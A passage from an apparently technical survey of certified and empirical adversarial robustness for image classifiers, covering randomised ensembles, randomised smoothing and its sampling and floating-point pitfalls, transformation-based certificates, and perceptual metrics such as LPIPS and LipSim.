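The lead disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss over all the models, which may lead to a point that fools none of them. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of 1. One linear model changes its answer once the input has moved 0.9 to the right, and another once it has moved 0.9 upwards. Moving right by 1 fools one of the two models, which causes an error half the time. But the averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only about 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither model. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack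 does not move the input at all.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for randomised ensembles that provably avoids this failure when the models are linear. They tested it on CIFAR-10 ensembles trained with Pinot and colleagues' method, across five network designs. The ensembles were about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the old test, but less robust than that network under the new one. Dbouk and Shanbhag later derived conditions under which such ensembles are useful, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). They also proposed a training method, BARRE, and report that it works against strong ℓ∞ attacks.

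### The matching-penny gap

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mixture gains. They assume the attacker knows every model and its probability of being drawn, but not which one is drawn. A classifier's risk is its average chance of error when the attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input.

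For a given input, let V be the total probability of the models that an attacker could fool if it could use a different change for each. Let M be the largest total probability of models that a single change can fool at once. The difference V − M is called the matching-penny gap, after a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins only if the choices match. Similarly, an attacker facing a mixture wins only by targeting the model that the defender draws.

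Averaging V over all inputs gives the average risk of the separate models, while averaging M gives the risk of the mixture. Therefore

risk of the mixture = average risk of its models − average gap.

In one of their examples, half of all inputs lie at a single point of class 1. The other half are split equally among three points of class 0, P, Q and R. The best linear classifiers can protect the class 1 point and only one of the other three. Suppose f1 protects P and f2 protects Q. An attacker can fool either classifier at R, but no single change fools both. The table gives the chance of an error under attack when the mixture draws f1 or f2 with equal probability.

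| Input | Share of inputs | f1 | f2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 point | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Q | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| R | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Risk** | | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

Only R has a gap. It is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and R makes up a sixth of the inputs, so the average gap is 1/12. Subtracting that from 1/3 gives 1/4.

Mixing does not always help. If the models' decision boundaries are parallel, a change that fools the least fragile of the vulnerable models fools them all, so the gap is zero and the mixture is no better than its best member. Mixing in a weaker model also raises the average risk. If two equally likely models differ in risk by 10 percentage points, the average gap must exceed 5 points for the mixture to beat the better model.

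### Why two classes do not need a random answer

In the example, a deterministic classifier that returns class 1 only when f1 and f2 both do is better still. At P and at Q, one of the two models returns class 0 under every allowed perturbation. At R, no single perturbation makes both models return class 1. At the class 1 point, both models return class 1 under every allowed perturbation. The risk is therefore zero. This classifier is not linear, because its class 1 region is a wedge between two lines. Randomness helped in this example only because the choice was limited to linear classifiers.

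Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that something similar holds for every problem with two classes. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier returns class 1 for input x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic rule that returns class 1 whenever h(x) is above t. The proof has three steps:

1. Drawing t uniformly at random for each query reproduces the original classifier, because h(x) exceeds t with probability h(x). The randomised classifier is therefore a mixture of threshold rules.
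2. To attack an input of class 0, the best strategy is to raise h as far as possible. That one change fools every threshold rule that any permitted change could fool, so the matching-penny gap is zero. The same holds for class 1, with h lowered instead.
3. With no gap, the risk of the mixture equals the average risk of the threshold rules. At least one rule is as good as the average.

A classifier could add noise to an image once and return the noisy copy's label. For two classes, some deterministic rule that compares the share of noisy copies receiving one label with a threshold is at least as robust. Randomised smoothing sets this threshold at one half, although the best threshold may be different.

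The threshold theorem is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues because their attacker incurs a penalty for making changes, while the attacker in the theorem does not. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable deterministic classifier exists. A designer restricted to a particular family of networks may not have access to it, so a mixture could still be useful.

The theorem fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally common inputs, each of a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. For each pair of inputs, there are then points that the attacker can reach from either one. A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at each shared point, so it can protect at most one corner, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal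 probability at these shared points. The attacker then succeeds half the time at every corner, so the risk is 1/2. Two classes are not enough for this example, because two of the corners would have the same class and would not conflict.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, used graph theory to study such conflicts. They identified three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help, and constructed several distributions in which it significantly reduces the lowest possible risk. Their analysis covers data with discrete points. The constructed examples do not show whether real image sets contain enough of these conflicts to matter.

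When an attacker can try again, average risk also makes randomised answers look safer than they are. If a mixture errs half the time on an altered image, five independent attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least one error. A single error may be enough for someone trying to get one forbidden picture past a filter. Keane Lucas and others have studied such persistent attackers.

### Fixing the random draws in advance

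A designer can also remove the randomness from an existing defence. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw the random numbers once, store them, and take a majority vote over the resulting fixed classifiers. An attacker who knows the stored numbers could look for an input on which this vote goes wrong. Their theorem shows that, with enough draws, the vote is reliable on every permitted alteration at once.

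Suppose that, for a given image, no permitted change raises the randomised classifier's chance of error above 1/2 − η. If N is the number of permitted changes, the theorem requires

(100/η²) · log(N/δ)

stored draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed vote then fails on at most a share δ of inputs, plus those where the attacker could already push the chance of error above 1/2 − η. A similar theorem covers certification procedures, with the median of several radii in place of a majority vote.

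The number of draws depends on the logarithm of N, so it stays finite even for enormous perturbation sets, but it can be impractical. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels allows up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions of an image. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 87 million draws. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but a smaller one would still require hundreds of thousands of draws.

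Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea with far fewer networks than the guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not cover their experiment. They took a defence that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones, and trained 11 networks with different fixed filters. On CIFAR-10, a vote over these networks had 63.0% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of filters in a single network. Some of this small gain may come from training 11 networks separately. The attacks may also have been too weak, because accuracy was higher under a standard suite of several attacks (67.0%) than under projected gradient descent alone.

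### How many samples a radius requires

For a smoothed classifier, the main cost of randomness is the number of times the network has to run. The limit of about 3.8σ on the certified radius applies to 100,000 noisy copies, and smaller samples lower it. If the true vote share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. With a permitted failure chance of 0.001, the lower confidence bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals 0.001. The largest possible radius is therefore

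σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

The table compares this limit with the radius for an image on which 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | All copies agree | 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.33σ |

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the limit on the certified radius by less than the one before, and a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million samples. But sampling this heavily mostly helps images whose votes are almost unanimous. When 99% of votes agree, 10,000 samples already give 95% of the radius that unlimited sampling would.

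Users can save a lot of computation without weakening the guarantee. One approach, developed by Václav Voráček in 2024, uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues tested this approach in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). It reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. With networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary smoothing at every radius.

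### Replacing the noisy votes with an approximation

Lin and colleagues wanted to go further and avoid running the network on noisy images at all. Their own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean image, and compute how its features (the values just before the last layer) respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond to noise of any size in the same proportion. Together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives an approximately normal distribution for the class scores.
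3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. A short formula, the Laplace bridge, provides its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the leading class has the highest probability. Calculate a lower confidence bound from this count, and use it as pA in the usual radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA).

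Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes little computation. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the method was up to 494 times faster.

The confidence bound applies to the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on how often the network itself returns the leading class on noisy images. More draws in step 4 make the estimate of the Dirichlet share more precise, but they cannot correct errors from steps 2 and 3.

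A one-dimensional case shows how large these errors can be. Suppose a network returns A, with constant scores, for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and returns B everywhere else. At an input of 0, tiny changes don't affect the scores, so step 2 predicts that noise won't either. But with σ = 0.5, only about 16% of noisy copies get label A.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of step 3. The bound holds when the class scores vary only slightly, contains an unspecified constant, and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. The method does not subtract the step 3 error from the radius.

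Their results indicate that the approximation fails badly. They used CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise and tested at σ = 0.5. At radius 0, a certificate requires only that the correct class gets more than half of the votes. Ordinary smoothing, which counts those votes directly, could establish this for 8.4% of images, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reported it for 85.4%. If both figures describe the same network, the supposed lower bound on the vote share was too high for about 77% of the images. Sampling error cannot explain this, because 100,000 copies leave only very close votes undecided.

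At radius 1.0, the method's reported certified accuracy is 75.2%, about twice the 38% that Salman and colleagues achieved with adversarially trained smoothed classifiers. The method does not make the ordinary network more robust. Laplace-bridged smoothing gives no guarantee, either for each input or on average, so the radius it outputs is an estimate, not a certificate.

### Certificates that hold only on average

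*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduced proxy certificates, which also avoid most of the sampling but come with a valid proof of a weaker statement. For each prediction, the method adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's confidence in it is above a threshold, or rejects it otherwise.

To set the threshold, the operator collects a few hundred unlabelled images like those the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Approving an image that has a full certificate is harmless, so the operator looks only at the images without one and chooses the lowest threshold at which the quick test rarely approves them.

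This rate has to be lower than the target, because an attacker can change images to make approval more likely. The smoothing theorem limits how much more likely. To keep false approvals below a share a at radius r, the rate on the clean calibration images must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ).

With a = 5% and σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is about 2.7% at r = 0.14, about 0.4% at r = 0.5, and less than 0.1% at r = 0.75. The calculation adds one false approval as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the measured rate is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. The basic method therefore cannot approve anything at r = 0.75 with a calibration set of this size. A variant that takes thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image can reach such radii.

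The results below are for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever a prediction fails the low-compute test. The shares include approved predictions that gave the wrong class.

| Method | Predictions approved | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each input |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average |
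| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | 829 | On average |

Fifty of the 51 runs determine the label by majority vote, and the remaining run is used to decide whether to approve it. The loss of coverage grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy alone approves 29.0% of predictions, compared with 54.7% for ordinary smoothing.

The fallback version approves 2.3 percentage points more predictions than ordinary smoothing, and these extra predictions all failed full certification. Falling back on a sound method therefore does not restore a guarantee for each input, because the quick test has already approved some predictions on its own. A system could keep the stronger guarantee by using the quick test only to choose which images to certify in full, since withholding a certificate is always safe.

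An average false-approval rate of 5% allows much higher rates for particular groups. If 4% of all inputs belong to one class, the test could falsely approve every attacked image in that class and still meet its target. The target also counts false approvals as a share of all inputs, so when the system approves only 56% of predictions, a 5% rate would mean that about 9% of the approved ones were false. The guarantee also assumes that the clean images behind future inputs resemble the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which image to start from breaks this assumption.

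The method suits uses such as auditing a large dataset, where a known error rate is acceptable. It is a poor substitute for smoothing when an attacker needs only one success. The variant that needs the least computation runs the network once, using the same noisy copy for both the label and the approval. Its answer is therefore random, as in a randomised ensemble, and its guarantee does not apply to any fixed prediction.

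### When rounding invalidates a certificate

Rounding can cause even the full procedure to issue a false certificate, regardless of sample size. The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that a classifier can use the rounding to identify the image to which noise was added.

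Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.8363, which it rounds to 0.836. Adding the same noise to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.0123, with no loss. A classifier can now test a noisy value by subtracting 0.824 and adding it back:

- Starting from 0.836, the subtraction gives 0.012, and the addition gives 0.836 again.
- Starting from 0.0123, the subtraction gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. The addition then gives 0.012, so the last digit has changed.

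The test shows whether a noisy value could have come from 0.824. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier from this test in ordinary computer arithmetic, using a pixel value of 210/255 and σ = 0.5. At that value, all 100,000 noisy copies passed, and the standard calculation with a deliberately simple confidence bound certified a radius of 1.26. At a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away and so within that radius, 46% passed, and the smoothed classifier gave the other answer.

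The proof of the theorem relies on the noise around an image overlapping heavily with the noise around a nearby one. After rounding, the two sets of noisy values differ slightly in each coordinate, and these differences compound across the image. If each of 1,536 coordinates (half of those in a CIFAR-10 image) has a 99% chance of taking a value that could have come from either image, the chance that all of them do is about 2 in 10 million. The votes at one image then carry almost no information about the votes at its neighbour.

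Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The standard procedure gave it 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, but every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. An ordinary network architecture can implement such a base classifier, so a dishonest company could fake certificates on a test set it knew in advance. There is no evidence that the same failure occurs in honestly trained networks.

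Their repair relies on image pixels being whole numbers from 0 to 255. It rounds every noisy pixel to a whole number before it enters the network. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, and the theorem holds for any base classifier.

The program that generates normal noise also makes small errors, which rounding alone does not fix. The repaired procedure therefore avoids that program. For each whole number k, it calculates the exact probability that a noisy pixel would round to k, which is the area under the normal curve between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5. It then uses random 64-bit integers to draw whole numbers with these probabilities. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one pixel differs from an exact draw is below 0.0004%. Rounding inside the network is harmless because it too is part of the base classifier.

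In the rigged example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a network trained without rigging, its certified accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the standard procedure's at every radius. The repair is more complicated for inputs that are not whole numbers.

The extra computing time depends on whether the operator reuses the noise. Certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with one stored set of 100,000 noise patterns for all images, and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each image. The standard procedure took 9.82 seconds. Reuse is valid for measuring accuracy on a fixed test set, although failures on different images are then no longer independent. It is riskier in a deployed system, because an attacker who learned the stored patterns could search for an image on which they produce a misleading vote. The permitted failure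 chance of 0.001 applies only if the noise is independent of the input.

Other certificates must also allow for rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of linear classifiers, whose certificates are mathematically exact, and of a network checked by a leading verifier. It proposes interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range always contains the true value. For Lipschitz networks, Voráček and Hein expect the errors to be very small, because a network that cannot magnify an attacker's changes also cannot magnify rounding errors much.

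## Can a guarantee match what people perceive?

Even a correctly computed certificate is only as useful as its perturbation set. A norm ball can leave out a harmless one-pixel shift of the image and include a picture of a different object. The mathematics does not require a norm ball, though. Brau and colleagues define a Lipschitz function for any two spaces with a measure of distance, so in principle a designer could replace the ℓ2 norm with a distance that agrees with human judgement. It is difficult to find a set that people would accept and that still allows a proof. Some researchers use named transformations such as rotation, some measure distance with a neural network, and some learn the set from examples.

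### Rotation, blur and other named transformations

Rotating a photograph by 10° changes most of its pixels, but a single number describes the change. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to that number instead of to the pixels. To protect a classifier against brightness changes, for example, it runs the base classifier on many copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a random amount, and takes a vote. The perturbation set contains every version of the image that the transformation can produce within a stated range.

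The proof is simplest when applying a transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with a different setting. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every pixel and the defender then adds a random amount b, the total is 0.1 + b. The attack only shifts the centre of the noise, as in ordinary smoothing. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a vote share of p for the leading class, no brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

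This calculation is one-dimensional however many pixels the image has, so the √d barrier does not arise. With σ = 0.2 and a 99% vote, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 0.47 has an ℓ2 length of about 180, while the largest radius in the ImageNet tables for ordinary smoothing is 3.

Gaussian blurs also add up when measured by the squared radius of the kernel. Since an attacker cannot blur by a negative amount, Li and colleagues use exponential noise, which is never negative. An attacker who blurs the image by α removes the lightest blurs from the vote and makes each of the remaining ones e^(λα) times as likely, where 1/λ is the average amount of noise. If the base classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the attacker can raise that share to at most e^(λα)%. The vote is safe until this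 reaches 50%, at α = 3.9/λ. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would certify only 2.3/λ.

Rotation is harder because it requires interpolation. After a rotation, most points of the new pixel grid fall between points of the old one, so the program averages neighbouring pixels. Rotating by 15° twice therefore gives a slightly different image from rotating by 30° once. Similarly, moving the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel move gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single move of one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

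Li and colleagues deal with this by returning to pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image to many evenly spaced angles within the range.
2. Certify each rotated copy with ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Every copy must get the same label, and the smallest certified ℓ2 radius counts.
3. Prove that at every angle in between, the rotated image lies within that radius of one of the copies.

For the third step, they calculate a limit on how fast the image can change with the angle, then measure the actual changes on a much finer grid of angles. Because of this limit, the distance can exceed the measured values only slightly between neighbouring grid points. The finer grid requires no extra runs of the classifier. With 556 angles and 200 finer steps between each pair, the calculation took less than two seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

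The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images. The last column is for an ordinary network, which classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly.

| Transformation | Range | Certified | Under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
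| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The defence helps most against changes in brightness, contrast and blur. Under attack, the ordinary network did about as well on rotation and better on scaling. Rotation certificates were more useful on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images for the same ±30° range and the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.4%.

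Some of these sets are simple enough that a designer may not need noise. Subtracting an image's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same result for every brightness and contrast setting, as long as no pixel is cut off at black or white. A shift of up to 100 pixels allows only about 31,000 whole-pixel moves, so a program could check them one by one.

The designer uses human judgement to choose the transformation and its range. Few people would dispute, for example, that a photograph of a car still shows a car after a 10° rotation. But each set contains only a few of the changes an attacker could make. A set of uniform brightness changes excludes brightening one half of a picture more than the other. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet images against a combination of rotation of up to 30°, brightness changes of up to 20% and any further ℓ2 change of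 up to 0.05. Changing one colour channel of a single pixel by 13 grey levels already exceeds that last limit.

### Distances measured by a neural network

A perceptual metric is an attempt to cover all such changes with one number. The best known is LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and others introduced in 2018. It runs two images through the same image-recognition network and compares the values inside the network instead of the pixels. At each position in each layer, it rescales the list of values to length 1, so that only their relative sizes matter. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer and joins all the results into one long list, φ(x). The distance between images x and y is

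d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂.

Some versions also weight the values to fit human judgements of similarity, but the unweighted version already agrees with people fairly well.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, defined the neural perceptual threat model, a perturbation set containing every image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Their strongest attack uses gradient ascent to increase the classifier's loss minus a penalty for leaving the set. It reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

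They then trained a classifier on such attacks and tested it against five other kinds of change: ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial distortion, recolouring and JPEG-style changes. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% after adversarial training for ℓ2 changes and 0.5% after training for ℓ∞ changes. Training against a perceptual set therefore gave the classifier some robustness to attacks it had not seen.

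These figures are empirical. An LPIPS ball has a complicated, non-convex shape in pixel space. When an attack produces an image outside the ball, Laidlaw and colleagues can only approximate the nearest point inside it, and proving something about every point in the ball is harder still.

### A proof in LPIPS distance

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, built the classifier from the metric itself, so they did not have to work with the shape of the ball. It stores several learned points, called prototypes, for each class. For a new image x, it computes φ(x) and returns the class of the nearest prototype.

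The simplest certificate uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose the nearest prototype of the correct class is at an LPIPS distance of 0.9 from the input, and the nearest prototype of any other class is at 1.3. A change of LPIPS size r can raise the first distance by at most r and lower the second by at most r, so the predicted class cannot change while r is below half the gap, or 0.2.

The worst case for the simple bound requires moving directly away from one prototype and directly towards the other at the same time, which is usually impossible. The points equally far from both prototypes form a flat boundary, and the distance to that boundary gives a better bound. If the prototypes are 1.0 apart, this bound is (1.3² − 0.9²)/(2 × 1.0) = 0.44, more than twice the simple bound.

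Voráček and Hein improved the bound again by excluding points that no image could produce. The values in φ(x) are never negative, and each rescaled list has a fixed length, so φ(x) lies on a small part of a product of spheres. The boundary may be much further away along those spheres than in a straight line.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 80.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.5% certified accuracy for LPIPS changes, which was the first certified result for LPIPS. In the same comparison, an uncertified network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained had 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images and at most 9.8% under attack.

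But the classifier was fragile under ordinary norm attacks:

| ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under attack | ℓ2 limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |

The certificates are still correct, because when an attack succeeds on a certified image, the altered image must lie outside the certified LPIPS ball. At 4/255, only 2% of images survived the attack, so at least 38.5% of the test images had both a certificate and an adversarial example in which no value changed by more than four grey levels. The two pictures would look almost identical to a person, but their LPIPS distance is large.

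### Attacks on the metric itself

Pixel distances match perception poorly, so researchers use a neural network to decide which changes are small. This makes perceptual metrics circular, because the network is also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested how well DreamSim, a metric that combines three large image networks, withstands attack. The test used NIGHTS, a set of image triplets for which people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. DreamSim agreed with the human choice 96.16% of the time. Agreement fell to 46.27% after an attack changed the reference picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and to 0.93% at a distance of 2.0. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 2.0 is about 1.3 grey levels per coordinate.

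A metric can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a small distance between pictures that look nothing alike. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed a plain grey image until its features closely matched those of a photograph, but the result looked like noise. The features came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

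If the metric assigns large distances to invisible changes, the certified set leaves out attacks that it should cover. If it assigns small distances to large visible changes, the set may include pictures of something else, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will wrongly give them the original label.

LipSim addresses the first failure by giving the metric a bounded Lipschitz constant. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim's features, then tuned it on the human choices in the NIGHTS dataset. The network maps each image to a feature vector of ℓ2 norm 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the dot product of their vectors. Changing one image's pixels by r in ℓ2 norm therefore changes its distance to any other image by at most r.

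A sharper certificate covers the choice between two pictures. Suppose LipSim places picture A closer to the reference x than picture B. Its margin is

m = d(x, B) − d(x, A) = f(x)·(f(A) − f(B)).

If an attacker changes only x, by an ℓ2 distance of r, f(x) moves by at most r and the margin m falls by at most r‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂. The choice therefore cannot change while r is below m/‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂.

The version with the best certified score at the smallest radius agreed with people on 82.89% of unaltered triplets. Its answers both agreed with people and were certified on 66.39% of triplets at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 44.90% at 72/255 and 23.46% at 108/255. The guarantee again covers an ℓ2 ball, here a fairly small one. It shows that slight pixel changes can't change the metric's distances much, but it doesn't show that the metric places a shifted picture close to the original or a picture of a different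 object far from it.

Later certificates for image similarity also use the ℓ2 norm. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that services use to recognise copies of known pictures. Its certificate guarantees that a matching picture will still match after any ℓ2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). To raise p and make the match more stable, the method makes an imperceptible change to the reference picture before publication. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter only the picture submitted later, not the reference.

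In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) aim to bound the scores of image-quality models, including LPIPS and DreamSim. Noise on the pixels hides the fine flaws that such models should detect, so their method adds noise to the features instead. It runs the main network once, scores 2,000 noisy copies of its features, and reports the median score with a lower and an upper limit. These limits provably hold for changes to the features up to a given size, σ_f.

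To turn this into a limit on pixel changes, Shumitskaya and colleagues divide σ_f by the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change at that image. This is exact only for a linear network. Suppose a single feature is x², for x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.05 its slope is 0.1, so with σ_f = 0.05 the formula permits a change of 0.5 in x. But moving x to 0.55 raises the feature by 0.3, which is six times σ_f. They abstain when the stretching factor is nearly zero, which excludes the most extreme cases. For other images, the pixel radius is an estimate rather than a certificate.

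Adversarial training has produced much stronger metrics than these methods, but without proofs. Croce and colleagues compared several metrics on NIGHTS by attacking the reference picture in each triplet.

| Metric | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
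| The same, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people on unaltered pictures by 5 points, although it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. When they repeated the grey-image experiment on an adversarially trained CLIP model, the result was a recognisable version of the photograph, so the second failure also became less severe.

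They also tested a filter for explicit images that compares each new picture with labelled examples. Attackers changed explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to make them resemble safe ones. The filter still caught 75.0% of them with adversarially trained CLIP features, 26.2% with LipSim and 4.2% with ordinary CLIP. For a filter in use today, adversarially trained CLIP is a better choice than LipSim, even though it is uncertified.

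### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Some changes, such as fog or a new light source, have no convenient formula, but people can collect examples of them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator on pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and an altered version. The generator g takes the original x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is everything that it can produce from codes up to a certain length:

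S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

This is a ball in the space of codes, but among images it can have almost any shape.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes both pictures in a pair and outputs a range of codes for the difference between them. The generator then reconstructs the altered picture from the original and a code drawn from that range. The loss has one term for reconstruction errors and another that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, which the system can predict from the original alone. The second term keeps the codes for realistic changes within a ball of moderate size.

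Wong and Kolter prove that if both terms are small enough, the set has what they call the necessary subset property, which means that for each real altered picture, the set contains an image within a stated approximation error of it. The error can shrink to zero in theory, but they note that practical autoencoders may not reach zero.

For certification, they apply smoothing to the codes. They add Gaussian noise to the code, use the generator to produce an altered picture, and classify that picture. They repeat this and take a vote. The generator and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the usual formula gives a certified radius in the space of codes.

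They tested this on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of corruption at the highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Half of the real corruptions had codes shorter than 3.9, and three quarters shorter than 10.2. At the largest noise level, the classifier had 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. An adversarially trained network without a certificate had 66.1% and 55.6% accuracy under attack at those radii.

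The half of all corruptions within the median radius includes more of some kinds than others, because codes for some kinds have larger norms. Even a ball of radius 5, which contains all the defocus blur and JPEG compression, leaves out snow, frost and fog. The certificates therefore cover the milder corruptions but miss the weather effects that motivate learning a perturbation set.

A second experiment used a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. At a radius that covered half of the lighting changes, the certified pixel accuracy was 12.4%. An adversarially trained network reached 39.4% accuracy under attack at the same radius.

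A certificate covers only the images its generator can produce, and it does not show how far those are from real corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the closest image the generator could produce differed from the real corrupted image by a mean squared error of 0.005, an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A designer could try to close this gap with an ordinary ℓ2 certificate around each generated image, but current methods certify few CIFAR-10 images even at a radius of 2.5.

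The perturbation set can also be too broad. At the full radius in the lighting experiment, attacks began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects. It would be reasonable for a network to misclassify those pixels.

The certificate may also not hold in a deployed system. The proof describes a vote in which noise is added to the attacker's code before the generator makes the picture, but an operator receives only the finished picture, without the original or the code. Running the same procedure on a foggy picture therefore adds a second corruption to the fog. The certificate carries over only if two corruptions in a row have the same effect as a single corruption whose code is the sum of theirs. Brightness changes have this property, but interpolated rotations do not. The autoencoder's training does not enforce it, and in the CIFAR-10 tests the generator learned only from pairs whose first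 picture was unaltered.

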